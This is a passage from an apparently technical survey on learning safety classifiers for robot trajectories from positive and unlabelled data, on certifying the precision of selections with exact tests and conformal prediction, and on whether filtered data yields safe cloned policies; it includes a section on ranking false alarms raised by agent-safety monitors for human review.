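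The method now relies on the cutoff instead of the assumption. With a cutoff of zero, it would treat almost every state that the expert didn't visit as unsafe, and Peng and Billard admit that choosing the value can be tricky. A safe but unusual manoeuvre far from any demonstration would still count as unsafe. The method offers little help for evaluation, since its "reliably unsafe" states are again the easy ones.

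### What an unknown safe share changes

If the random-draw assumption does hold, not knowing the safe share does less harm than one might expect. Seo and colleagues show why for DexDICE's classifier, which compares the cautious expert's demonstrations with the pool. Let $d_S$, $d_N$ and $d_U$ be the frequencies of a given state-action pair in safe behaviour, in unsafe behaviour and in the pool. The pool is a mixture of the other two:

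$$d_U=\alpha\,d_S+(1-\alpha)\,d_N .$$

Dividing by $d_S$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{d_N}{d_S}=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{d_U}{d_S}-\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The left side measures how much more common the pair is in unsafe behaviour than in safe behaviour, which is what a safety classifier needs. The classifier can learn the ratio $d_U/d_S$ on the right from the demonstrations and the pool. For any value of $\alpha$, the left side rises whenever that ratio rises, so both rank the pairs in the same order. Not knowing the safe share therefore affects where the threshold should be, but not the ranking.

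For example, if a pair is twice as common in the demonstrations as in the pool, an instance of it in the pool is safe with probability $\alpha\,d_S/d_U = 2\alpha$. That is 20% if 10% of the pool is safe, and 80% if 40% is. For a pair 1.25 times as common in the demonstrations, the probability is 12.5% or 50% in the same two cases. The first pair ranks higher in both, but whether to accept it depends on $\alpha$.

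Peng and Billard's first paper derives the same kind of shift for a classifier that outputs probabilities. If every safe state has the same chance $f$ of carrying a label, then

$$P(\text{labelled}\mid x)=f\cdot P(\text{safe}\mid x).$$

A classifier trained to tell labelled states from unlabelled ones therefore outputs the probability of safety multiplied by $f$. To accept states that are more likely safe than not, the threshold must be $0.5f$ instead of 0.5. With $f=0.2$, an output of 0.12 means a 60% chance of safety, and the usual threshold of 0.5 would reject every state.

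The ranking also determines which scorer has the larger ROC area, even without any unsafe examples. Compare a random known safe trajectory with a random one from the pool. With probability $\alpha$ the second is also safe, and the first then scores higher half the time. So

$$\text{area against the pool}=\frac{\alpha}{2}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{ROC area}.$$

Scorers D and E, whose true ROC areas are 0.75 and 0.89, have areas of 0.725 and 0.85 against the pool. Both are underestimates, but E still ranks above D.

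Estimating precision does require knowing what share of the pool is safe. *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (Claesen and colleagues, 2015) shows how to estimate any measure based on the four outcome counts, along with ROC and precision-recall curves, and concludes that the problem essentially reduces to estimating the share of positives. An error in that share changes the estimated precision by the same proportion. A developer who believed that 12% of our pool was safe, instead of 10%, would calculate a precision of 0.84 for A.

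Recall, estimated from the known safe examples, gives an upper bound on $\alpha$, the share of the pool that is safe. The safe trajectories that a classifier accepts make up $\alpha\cdot\text{recall}$ of the pool. This cannot exceed $s$, the share of the pool it accepts, so $\alpha$ is at most $s/\text{recall}$. The bound is 0.14 for A and 0.22 for C. If a stricter threshold selects only safe trajectories, the bound at that threshold equals $\alpha$. One could therefore try many thresholds and take the lowest bound, but very strict thresholds accept few known examples, which makes the ratios noisy, and the lowest of many noisy ratios tends to be too low.

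Peng and Billard suggest a similar shortcut, setting $f$ to the classifier's highest output on any demonstrated state and assuming that at least one such state is certainly safe. The threshold then depends on a single extreme score. In their experiments, they set $f$ by hand instead.

### Auditing a random sample

A more direct way to measure precision is to have somebody label a random sample of the selected trajectories. If 90 of 100 are safe, the 95% interval for precision is about 0.82 to 0.95. If the true precision were 0.82, a sample of 100 would contain 90 or more safe trajectories only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.95, the sample would contain 90 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. Four times as many labels would roughly halve the width of the interval, so 360 safe out of 400 gives about 0.87 to 0.93.

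These figures apply when the selection is much larger than the sample. A's selection has only 100 trajectories, so labelling all of them would give its precision exactly. The interval also assumes that the labels are correct and that the threshold was fixed in advance. Anyone who tries several thresholds on the same labels and keeps the one that looks best needs a method for choosing a threshold with a guarantee.

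Labelling the selection is a much better use of 100 labels than estimating the safe share $\alpha$ first. A random 100 trajectories from the whole pool would contain about 10 safe ones, which gives an interval for $\alpha$ of 0.05 to 0.18. Since A's precision is $7\alpha$, its interval would be 0.34 to 1.23, although precision cannot exceed 1.

Recall is harder to audit because it depends on the safe trajectories that the classifier rejected, which are rare in a large group. Classifier A rejected 900 trajectories, 30 of them safe. Suppose an auditor has labelled all 100 selected trajectories, found the 70 safe ones, and has 60 labels left for the rejected group. On average, those 60 will include two safe trajectories. Each represents 15 safe trajectories in the rejected group, because the group is 15 times the size of the sample.

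| Safe trajectories among the 60 | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.54 |

The first row would occur about one time in eight, and the auditor might then conclude that A misses nothing. Even with the expected result of two, the 95% interval for the number missed is about 4 to 104, so recall could be from 0.40 to 0.95. To estimate recall to within about 0.1 either way, the auditor would need to label roughly 320 items in the rejected group, more than a third of it.

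*Stratified sampling* uses the labels more efficiently. The auditor divides the rejected trajectories into groups by score, labels a random sample from each group, multiplies the safe share of each sample by the size of its group, and adds the results. If C is A with a looser threshold, the 100 rejected trajectories with the safest scores contain 20 safe ones, and the other 800 contain 10. The auditor might label 20 from the first group and 40 from the second, so each safe trajectory found counts as 5 in the first group and 20 in the second. On average, the samples would contain 4 safe trajectories from the first group and 0.5 from the second, which gives the correct total of 4 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 30.

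The estimate has the smallest sampling error when labels are divided among the groups in proportion to each group's size times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of the group that is safe. Here that means about 19 labels for the first group and 41 for the second. An auditor has to guess $p$ beforehand, but a rough guess is enough because the sampling error changes little near the best division.

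With the 20 and 40 labels, the standard error of the estimated number of missed safe trajectories falls from about 20 to about 16, the same as with 93 labels spread evenly over the rejected group. The gain is modest because the large group still causes most of the uncertainty. About 60% of the time, the 40 labels there include no safe trajectory, and each one found adds 20 to the estimate. Stratification would help much more if the scorer scored nearly all the missed safe trajectories close to the threshold.

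Known safe examples can provide a tighter estimate of recall. If A accepts 42 of 60, the 95% interval is about 0.57 to 0.81, compared with 0.40 to 0.95 from 60 labels on the rejected group. But those 60 examples must be a random sample of the safe class, and finding them by randomly sampling a pool that is one-tenth safe would take about 600 labels. A sensible compromise is to use the available known safe examples and then run a small audit of the rejected group. If the audit turns up many more safe trajectories than the estimated recall implies, the known examples were probably too easy.

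### Finding false alarms

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to monitors that watch software agents. A cautious monitor raises many alarms about harmless runs, and people have to review every alarm. Across four combinations of monitor and benchmark, 239 of 510 alarms were false. The aim is to put the false alarms at the top of the review list, so safe is again the positive class.

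Each combination had 40 verified-safe runs that the monitor had passed, and several hundred unlabelled alarms for training. The labels of the 510 test alarms stayed sealed until every ranking was final, so the labels could not influence the method.

The 40 safe runs are far from a random sample. The monitor passed all of them, so they include no false alarms, which are safe runs that it flagged. Estimating the monitor's recall from these 40 runs would therefore give 100%. An ordinary classifier trained to separate them from the alarms might relearn the monitor's decisions, including its mistakes.

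To adjust for this, Yan and colleagues shift the internal representations of the safe runs towards the boundary between passed and flagged runs, and reduce the training penalty for giving a high safety score to an alarm that already looks harmless. They train three networks from different random starting points and teach a fourth to reproduce the median of their rankings. Finally, they refine the ranking by comparing each alarm with groups of safe runs and with other alarms.

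The table below shows how many false alarms a reviewer would find by starting at the top of each list. PULDA is the best of eight earlier positive-unlabelled methods in the comparison. The results for the two trained methods are averages over three training runs, and the random column is calculated from the share of false alarms in each combination.

| Alarms reviewed | Random order | Monitor's own score | PULDA | Yan and colleagues |
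|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 17.0 | 22.7 |
| 52 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 31.0 | 37.0 |
| 104 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 65.0 |

The monitors' own scores rank alarms no better than a random order, so changing the threshold would not have separated false alarms from real ones. The new ranking identifies false alarms well at the very top of the list, with a precision of 0.84 in the first 27 alarms, but those contain under a tenth of all the false alarms. Over the whole list it is much weaker, with an average ROC area of 0.62. About four of the first 27 alarms are real, so dismissing them automatically would be unsafe. Yan and colleagues intend the ranking only to set the order of human review.

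The experiment also shows that biased examples are hard to correct for. One existing method corrects for the bias by modeling how likely each safe run was to end up among the known ones. Its average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.541, barely above the 0.534 of the monitors' own scores, while the new method reached 0.644. The area rose from 0.593 with 10 known safe runs to 0.665 with 80.

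Not knowing the safe share did little harm to the ranking, much as the mixture equation suggests. Yan and colleagues' method uses the training data to compute how many alarms to protect from the training penalty. The result was 1% to 2.4% of the alarms, while the true share of false alarms was 39% to 58%. They do not present their number as an estimate of that share, and when they multiplied it by factors from 0.5 to 8, the area under the precision-recall curve stayed between 0.615 and 0.644.

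The share of alarms that are false does affect how useful the list is. In a larger test on another benchmark, only 638 of 4,054 alarms were false. The first 5% of the list, about 203 alarms, contained 94 false ones, compared with 66 for PULDA and 34 for the monitors' own scores. The relative improvement over PULDA was larger than before, but fewer than half of the top alarms were now false.

### Tuning on known safe samples

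Known examples can also guide how a classifier is built. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers recordings with almost no violations, because somebody stopped the robot whenever it came close to one. Its method, PROCO, gives a language model the safety rule in words and has it write a cost function, a short program that labels each state safe or unsafe.

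To be kept, the program must flag every one of 100 known unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the known safe ones. If it fails either condition, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times. With safe as the positive class, the second condition requires a recall between 70% and 90%.

Aiming below full recall makes sense here because the safe samples are known to be safe only at the moment of recording. In some of them, the robot is about to hit something and can no longer stop. Xue and colleagues want the program to flag such states, which it can do crudely by flagging everything close to a hazard.

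In one task, a robot pushes a box among hazards and pillars. The rule forbids coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar.

| Version | Hazard distance flagged | Pillar distance flagged | Known safe samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| Second | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| Third | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | accepted (10–30%) |

The other check mattered for a two-legged walker with a speed limit. The program received only the speed at the end of each step, which can differ from the speed during the step. A version that flagged speeds within 5% of the limit caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples, and a version with a 10% margin caught 99. The language model then widened the margin to 15%.

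The feedback appears to help. Xue and colleagues added PROCO to an existing training method and tested the resulting policies on 17 simulated tasks. The policies stayed within the cost limit on 8 tasks with the language model's first program, and on 15 with up to ten rounds of feedback. The average cost fell from 1.45 to 0.60 times the limit, and reward barely changed. Because the feedback covers both checks, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

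Neither check measures how good the final program is. The 10% to 30% range reflects a choice about how cautious to be, and the right figure depends on how many recorded states really were close to a violation. The 100 unsafe samples guided the revisions, so catching all of them is partly a result of tuning. Even with a perfect score on 100 fresh unsafe samples drawn at random, the program could still miss up to 3% of unsafe states.

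## Can a small labelled sample guarantee a clean selection?

If a developer uses the same labelled trajectories to choose a threshold and to estimate precision at that threshold, the estimate tends to be too high, because the chosen threshold scored well partly by luck. Suppose the developer wants a precision of 0.75 and tries twelve thresholds, each on its own 30 labels, and the true precision is 0.70 at all of them. Any one threshold has about a 28% chance of appearing to reach 0.75, but the chance that at least one of the twelve does is 98%. In practice, a loose selection contains the stricter ones, so thresholds share labels and the effect is smaller.

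A threshold chosen on a small labelled sample can perform much worse than expected. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, study searches in which a small model scores every record and a person or a larger model labels a few, for example to find hummingbirds in months of video. When the target precision was 90%, the method earlier systems used to choose thresholds achieved less than 65% in over half of 100 runs, and as little as 20% in some. Medical screening has the same problem. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* found that choosing the best cutoff on samples of 100 people overstated the share of depressed people detected by 6.4 percentage points on average. With samples of 1,000, the error was still 1.8 points.

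Kang and colleagues correct for this with confidence intervals, but these rely on an approximation that is accurate only for large samples. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) reports cases where the corrected method missed its target more than 75% of the time, although its stated failure rate was 10%.

### Testing thresholds from strict to loose

Haroon and Fleming use an exact test, which is valid for samples of any size, and try the thresholds in a fixed order:

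1. Score the pool and fix twelve thresholds in advance. The strictest keeps the top 15% of the pool, the next 20%, and so on up to 70%.
2. Draw 200 trajectories at random from the whole pool, and have somebody judge whether each one went over budget.
3. At the strictest threshold, count the labelled trajectories inside the selection and how many of them are unsafe. Test whether the selection could still be more than 25% unsafe.
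4. If the test rules this out, move to the next threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure.
5. Return the last threshold that passed. If the first one failed, refuse to certify any.

The procedure guarantees at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe, and the user can choose other values for both percentages. It applies a general method from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which treats each threshold as a hypothesis to be tested.

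Twelve tests with a 10% error rate would normally give twelve chances to make a mistake, but the fixed order leaves only one. The procedure cannot certify the first selection in the sequence that is more than 25% unsafe, or any later selection, without passing the test at that first selection's threshold, and it passes that test at most 10% of the time. This holds even if the scorer is poor or the selections don't become steadily less safe as the threshold loosens.

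The usual alternative, the Bonferroni correction, runs all twelve tests but divides the 10% error rate equally among them, so each gets 0.83%. Haroon and Fleming found that this would have reduced the share of samples that lead to a certificate from 65% to 30% on the PointGoal1 navigation task.

A failure at the start of the fixed order ends the whole procedure. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) uses Learn then Test to decide when a group of medical language models should decline to answer. It avoids the fixed order because one wrong answer among the few top-scored questions can leave nothing certified, even when looser thresholds would pass. Haroon and Fleming reduce this risk by starting at the top 15%. At the top 5%, only about 10 of the 200 labels would fall inside, and a single unsafe one would make the test fail.

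### One test worked through

Suppose the pool has 2,000 trajectories. The strictest threshold keeps 300, and about 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories are among them. This selection breaks the 25% limit if 76 or more of its trajectories are unsafe. The test assumes that exactly 76 are unsafe, which is the hardest case to rule out, and calculates how often a random 30 would contain no more unsafe trajectories than the labelled 30 do.

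Write $M$ for the size of the selection, $K$ for the smallest number of unsafe trajectories that breaks the limit, $m$ for the number of labels inside the selection and $k$ for the number of those that are unsafe. The probability of finding $k$ or fewer is

$$p=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{M-K}{m-i}}{\binom{M}{m}}.$$

This is the *hypergeometric distribution*, which describes draws without replacement from a finite collection. The threshold passes if $p$ is at most 0.10. With $M=300$, $K=76$ and $m=30$:

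| Unsafe among the 30 labels | Observed precision | $p$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.007 | pass |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.028 | pass |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.080 | pass |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.177 | fail |

To certify a precision of 0.75, the sample can therefore contain at most four unsafe trajectories, which is an observed precision of about 0.87. Looser selections contain more labels, so they need a smaller margin. The top 70% would contain about 140 labels, of which up to 28 could be unsafe, which is an observed precision of 0.80.

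This caution means many good selections fail. With 30 labels, a selection whose true precision is 0.80 passes about a quarter of the time, even though it meets the target. At 0.85 it passes about half the time, and at 0.90 about four times in five.

The first test doesn't use about 170 of the 200 labels because they fall outside the selection. Zeighami and colleagues use labels more efficiently. They also go from strict to loose thresholds, but they collect labels for each threshold as they reach it, and stop when one appears to miss the target. If all 200 labels fell inside a large selection, it could pass with about 41 of them unsafe, an observed precision of 0.80. On eight real datasets, their method found up to 118% more of the wanted records than Kang and colleagues' method for the same precision target. Their labels come from a larger language model, so the guarantee covers agreement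 with that model, which may be wrong.

### How often the procedure certifies

Haroon and Fleming obtained certificates on four of their fifteen main tasks. The table shows the test that each certified selection passed. The number of unsafe labels is calculated from the reported $p$, and the last column uses the true labels of the whole selection.

| Task | Share of pool kept | Labels inside | Unsafe labels | $p$ | True unsafe fraction |
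|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 15% | 28 | 2 | 0.014 | 19.2% |
| Walker2d | 25% | 42 | 5 | 0.027 | 13.9% |
| CarGoal1 | 15% | 31 | 4 | 0.068 | 17.5% |
| PointGoal1 | 15% | 28 | 3 | 0.044 | 12.2% |

All four selections meet the 25% limit. HalfCheetah had the cleanest sample but the least clean selection, so the observed precision is a poor guide to which selection is best.

Four selections are too few to check a 10% error rate. Haroon and Fleming therefore repeated the procedure with 2,000 fresh random samples for each of nine main tasks and the five held-back ones, using several trained scorers and sample sizes from 50 to 400. The highest rate of false certification in any combination was 7.8%, on CarGoal1 with 400 labels. A mathematical proof already establishes the 10% limit, so this test mainly checks that the code is correct and shows how far the observed rates fall below the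 limit.

These are the results for some of the tasks with 200 labels. The second column gives the lowest unsafe fraction at any of the twelve thresholds.

| Task | Cleanest selection available | Samples that led to a certificate | Samples that led to a false one | False share of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRun | 4% unsafe | almost 100% | 0.3% | under 1% |
| PointGoal1 | 12% | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
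| Walker2d | 14% | 49% | 0.2% | under 1% |
| CarGoal1 | 17% | 33% | 4.2% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 19% | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| CarGoal2 | 21% | 16% | 2.1% | 13% |
| PointGoal2 | over 25% | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Ant | over 25% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 100% |

The certification rate depends almost entirely on how clean the top of the ranking is. A certificate requires only that the first test pass, so the quality of the ranking below the top 15% affects how far the procedure gets but not whether it certifies. Even on the four certified tasks, another sample could easily have led to a refusal.

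More labels help if a clean enough selection exists. The developer would need about 140 labels on PointGoal1, 318 on CarGoal1 and 501 on HalfCheetah to get a certificate half the time. Halving the gap between the cleanest selection and the 25% limit roughly triples the number of labels needed. If no selection meets the limit, the chance of a certificate is at most 10%, however many labels there are.

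The developer can also relax the limit, which makes it easier to meet but gives a much weaker guarantee. With a limit of 40% unsafe, the procedure certified a selection on eight of the nine main tasks used for this analysis. It almost never did so at 10%, and never at 5%.

After a refusal, Haroon and Fleming still return a selection, marked as uncertified. Its size is a cautious estimate of the number of safe trajectories in the pool. If 60 of the 200 labels were safe, for example, they would keep about the top 26% of the pool.

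The 200 labels could instead train a classifier, but the same labels could not then certify its selection. Haroon and Fleming tried using 100 for training and 100 for certification, and obtained certificates in 9% of runs. They obtained certificates in 11% of runs when they trained the scorer on comparisons of clips and used all 200 labels for certification. The difference is small, so a developer who cannot collect comparisons can split the labels and obtain certificates nearly as often.

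### Why rare certificates are often false

The 10% limit applies to all samples, including those that lead to a refusal. Someone with a certificate wants to know how often *certificates* are false, and that fraction can be much larger. On PointGoal2, no threshold gives a selection within the limit. About 5% of samples still pass because they look clean by chance, which is within the guarantee, but every resulting certificate is false.

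On HalfCheetah, the top 15% does meet the limit, but a fifth of the certificates are false. In those cases, the procedure went on to test a looser threshold, whose selection was 26% or 34% unsafe, and also passed it by chance.

The guarantee does limit the false share when certificates are common:

$$\Pr[\text{false}\mid\text{certified}]\le\frac{0.10}{\Pr[\text{certified}]}.$$

For PointGoal1 the limit is 15%, and the actual share is 7%. For HalfCheetah it is 42%, and the actual share is 20%. For PointGoal2 the formula gives a number above 1, so it doesn't limit the share.

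A developer with one sample doesn't know the certification rate and has to estimate it from the labels inside the strictest selection. Haroon and Fleming tested a limit based on such an estimate. It held in all 24 combinations of task and scorer where at least a tenth of samples led to a certificate, but in only one of the 16 where fewer did, so the estimate is least reliable where the developer most needs a warning. Estimating the chance of error directly from the sample that passed is even worse. This gave an average of 4% when the actual figure was 43%, because the samples that pass are the ones that look cleaner than the pool.

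Repeating the procedure after a refusal also breaks the guarantee. Someone who drew a new sample after every refusal on PointGoal2 would have a 38% chance of getting a false certificate within ten tries. *SafeRestore* (2026), which certifies the restoration of industrial inspection images, adds that such a guarantee doesn't cover training several models and keeping one that passes. A certificate is easier to trust if the developer reports how many attempts came before it.

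### Errors in the training comparisons

The scorer learns from comparisons of clips, and the 200 labels are used only to test it. Bad comparisons should therefore make the ranking worse, but they should not make false certificates more common than the guarantee allows.

Haroon and Fleming tested this by reversing up to 30% of the comparisons. At 30%, precision fell by 0.38 on Swimmer and by 0.05 to 0.14 on the navigation tasks. The false-certification rate was at most 10%, a level it reached once, on PointGoal1. They also simulated a judge whose mistakes occur mostly when two clips are about equally safe. This lowered precision by up to 0.33, again on Swimmer, and the highest false-certification rate was 8%. *Available Guardrails* (2026) proves that in a similar procedure, too, the quality of the score affects what gets certified but not the error rate.

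A little noise even helped on Walker2d. Reversing 5% of the comparisons raised precision from 0.834 to 0.855 and the certification rate from 46% to 77%. Haroon and Fleming think the noise kept the scorer from giving unreliable extreme scores at the top of the ranking.

All these tests left the 200 labels correct, and errors in those labels would be much more serious. Suppose the top 15% is 30% unsafe, but the labeller misses half of the unsafe episodes. The selection would look 15% unsafe and pass the first test about half the time, instead of 3% of the time. The guarantee depends on these labels being correct, so checking them carefully is more useful than checking the comparisons.

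### What the guarantee leaves out

The certificate limits the unsafe fraction of a selection but does not guarantee any level of recall. If 40% of a pool is safe and the certified selection is the top 15% with a precision of 0.87, its recall is only about 0.33.

A developer could ask for a guarantee on recall instead, but this is harder when safe trajectories are rare. Zeighami and colleagues prove that when there are few positives, no method can guarantee a recall target and achieve high precision. According to Kang and colleagues, guaranteeing both recall and precision may require an unlimited number of labels.

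The certificate also doesn't account for severity. Haroon and Fleming tried certifying instead that the selection's *average cost* is within budget. This version never certified falsely, but it certified only on PointGoal1, for 5% to 8% of samples. Very large costs are possible but rare, so a small sample can't rule them out.

The certificate also does not limit the cost of a policy trained on the selection, and it applies only to the pool that supplied the random sample. If the developer adds new recordings or uses the same threshold on data from another robot, the number of unsafe trajectories may differ, so the developer has to repeat the test.

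### Warnings with a guaranteed miss rate

*Conformal prediction* is a related way to get guarantees from few labels. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses it to warn of danger while a robot is running. A person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The last state of each stopped run is called an *error state*. The system later raises an alarm whenever the robot comes within distance $r$ of a known error state.

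To set $r$, they measure the distance from each of the $N$ error states to its nearest neighbour among the others. For a miss rate of at most $\varepsilon$, they sort these distances and take the one in position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil .$$

With 25 error states and a miss rate of 20%, the cutoff is the 21st smallest distance. The method works because a new error state from the same robot is equally likely to rank anywhere among the known ones by distance, so it is unlikely to be more isolated than nearly all of them. If a run becomes unsafe, its last state is an error state, so the limit on missed states also limits missed runs. The lowest miss rate that 25 examples can guarantee is 1/26, or about 4%.

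In one simulation, a quadcopter crashed into obstacles in 52% of its flights. With warnings based on 25 crashes and a 20% miss rate, none of 50 test flights crashed, because each flight ended when the alarm went off. In another simulation, a person watched 200 flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. Warnings based on camera images from 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones kept the average miss rate below the chosen level.

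This guarantee differs from Haroon and Fleming's in two ways. First, it holds on average over many possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can give a miss rate above the target. With a target of 20%, the true miss rate would exceed 30% for about 9% of sets in a simpler version of the method that keeps the 25 examples separate from training.

The other difference, which matters more for choosing training data, is that a limit on the miss rate does not guarantee any particular precision. The miss rate is the share of unsafe runs that pass as safe, which is the false positive rate when safe is the positive class. Precision also depends on recall and on the share of runs that are safe. Feldman and colleagues also put no limit on false alarms, although using safe examples as well as unsafe ones reduced them.

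Other robot monitors guarantee a limit on false alarms, but not on missed failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) set their alarm thresholds using only successful or normal runs. This is convenient when failures are rare, but missed failures matter more for safety.

All these guarantees assume that future runs resemble the recorded ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave can break this assumption. Feldman and colleagues tested the assumption by changing where the quadcopter started. When all the example flights had started on one side of the room, the miss rate rose well above its 5% target as more test flights started on the other side, but it stayed near 5% when a quarter of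 the example flights had started there.

Acting on the warnings can also change which failures occur. The quadcopter originally crashed in 52% of flights, so with a miss rate of 10%, unwarned crashes should occur in about 5% of flights. But when Feldman and colleagues made it steer around the flagged regions, it still crashed in 32% of flights, mostly near the corners of obstacles, which the warnings did not cover.

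## Does a better classifier produce a safer policy?

A certificate limits the unsafe fraction of the training data, but the developer wants a safe policy. Papers often conflate the quality of the classifier (how well its scores match true safety), the purity of the selection (its precision) and the safety of the policy trained on that selection. A weak classifier can produce a pure selection if the pool was already mostly safe, and a pure selection can produce an unsafe policy if the policy copies it badly.

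### Policies trained on filtered data

Haroon and Fleming cloned policies from the whole pool, from the truly safe trajectories alone, and from trajectories selected with their learned score. On the four tasks with a certificate, they also dropped the lower-return half of the selected trajectories.

| Training data | Tasks within budget, of fifteen | HalfCheetah: cost (return) | PointGoal1: cost (return) |
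|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 2 | 106 (2,596) | 37 (17.5) |
| Truly safe trajectories | 12 | 3 (2,170) | 13 (10.4) |
| Selected by learned score | 12 | 3 (2,124) | 9 (7.2) |

The second row requires a label on every trajectory, while the third requires 1,000 comparisons of clips and 200 labels. Policies trained on either kind of filtered data failed on the same three tasks: Swimmer, PointButton2 and PointCircle2. A classifier with perfect recall and precision would therefore not have increased the number of safe tasks, at least with behaviour cloning.

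An imperfect score can do better than perfect labels. With a slightly larger selection, the learned score again kept twelve tasks within budget. Perfect labels kept eleven of those twelve within budget, but the learned score gave the lower cost on nine of the eleven. Haroon and Fleming explain that the truly safe set includes every trajectory up to the budget, while the score favours those well below it. This leaves the policy more room for mistakes.

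### Retraining a different learner

The selection can also be used to train models other than a clone, such as a *constrained decision transformer* (CDT), a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent history, a target return and a target cost. When trained on the whole pool, the CDT exceeded the budget on all eight tasks with goals or buttons, even when the target cost was a fifth of the budget. Haroon and Fleming retrained it on certified selections from four tasks, with three selections per task and three training runs on each. All 36 runs were within budget, although three of the twelve selections were actually more than 25% unsafe.

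Half of those runs are weak evidence, because CDT was already safe on HalfCheetah and Walker2d when trained on the whole pool. The other two tasks are better evidence, since training on the purest selection reduced CDT's cost from 37 to 7 on CarGoal1 and from 37 to 5 on PointGoal1. The runs on filtered data had to leave out the synthetic examples that CDT normally adds to its training data, but leaving them out on the whole pool raised the costs to 52 and 47, so the reduction came from the filtering. However, return also fell by about 70% on both tasks.

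How pure the selection has to be depends on the learner. With the limit relaxed to 40% unsafe, these were the costs on PointGoal1, where the budget is 25:

| Training data | CDT's cost | Clone's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, 28% unsafe | 29 | 11 |
| Selection, 30% unsafe | 54 | 14 |
| Selection, 32% unsafe | 46 | 16 |
| Whole pool | 37 | 37 |

Across the eight tasks that could meet the looser limit, the clone was safe on 22 of 24 selections and CDT on 14. A clone averages over the actions in its data, so a safe majority can outweigh an unsafe minority. CDT imitates the trajectories with high returns, including unsafe ones when their returns are the highest. A precision of 0.70 may therefore be enough to train a safe policy with one learner but not with another.

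Sometimes a policy is unsafe because of the learner alone. On CarRun, one of the five held-back tasks, 54% of the pool was unsafe, but a policy cloned from the whole pool had a cost of 0.7 against a budget of 10. CDT exceeded the budget in one of three runs, even though it was trained on a selection that was only 5% unsafe.

### Good scores, clean data, unsafe policy

Swimmer is the clearest case of a good classifier followed by an unsafe policy. The learned score ordered 99.6% of held-out clip pairs correctly, and the selection was 14.5% unsafe, under the 25% limit, but the resulting policy had a cost of 59 against a budget of 20. On CarGoal2, the score had the lowest pair accuracy of the nine tasks examined, 79.8%, yet the policy stayed within budget.

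The 95% interval on the Swimmer cost is ±62, and the costs of cloned policies on this task vary widely however their data is selected. A different selection, in which 23% of the data was unsafe, gave a cost of 12. When Haroon and Fleming replaced their score with a classifier trained on 50, 100, 200 or 400 labels, the costs were 28, 174, 21 and 82. The Swimmer result therefore shows that clean data can produce an unsafe policy, but it is weak evidence about why.

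A policy can be unsafe even when its training set contains no unsafe trajectories. Policies cloned from only the truly safe trajectories exceeded the budget on three of twenty tasks, with costs of 37 on Swimmer (budget 20), 33 on PointButton2 and 44 on PointCircle2 (both budget 25). A policy that copied these trajectories faithfully would have stayed within budget, so the excess must come from errors in copying.

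Haroon and Fleming instead attribute the failures on PointButton2 and PointCircle2 to the contents of the pool. Their other results count against this explanation for PointCircle2, where CDT, trained on the whole pool with a target cost of 5, had an actual cost of 10 and a higher return than the clone of the safe trajectories. The pool evidently held enough information for a safe policy, but cloning failed to extract it.

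Gong and colleagues, in their work on trajectory classification, found a similar pattern over 38 tasks from three simulators. Policies cloned from only the safe trajectories had average costs between 58% and 82% of the limit, compared with two to three times the limit for policies cloned from all trajectories. The policies cloned from safe trajectories still exceeded the limit on several individual tasks.

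The average cost of the training data can also be a poor predictor of the policy's cost. On HalfCheetah, the lowest-return runs had about a third of the whole pool's average cost, but the policy cloned from them had a cost of 109, almost the same as the 106 for the policy cloned from the whole pool.

### Copying errors that compound

A cloned policy never matches its data exactly. A small error puts the robot in a state slightly unlike any in the selection, where it has no good example to copy, so its next error is likely to be larger. Haroon and Fleming give a standard bound on the damage:

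$$J_c(\pi)\ \le\ J_c(\pi_S)+2T^2c_{\max}\,\varepsilon .$$

The left side is the policy's expected cost, and $J_c(\pi_S)$ is the expected cost of the behaviour in the selection. $T$ is the number of steps, $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of one step, and $\varepsilon$ is the average gap between the action probabilities of the policy and those of the selection. $T$ is squared because the policy can make an error at each of the $T$ steps, and each error can affect all the steps that remain.

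With 1,000 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a gap of 0.001, the last term is 2,000, twice the highest cost an episode could have. Keeping it below 5 would require a gap of 2.5 in a million. The bound is therefore useless as a guarantee, as Haroon and Fleming acknowledge, but it shows why long tasks are harder. With 100 steps, the same gap adds at most 20. All three failures of clones trained on purely safe data came from the main tasks rather than the held-back ones, whose episodes last only 100 to 300 steps. That fits the explanation, though the two sets of tasks differ in other ways.

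### Too little data left

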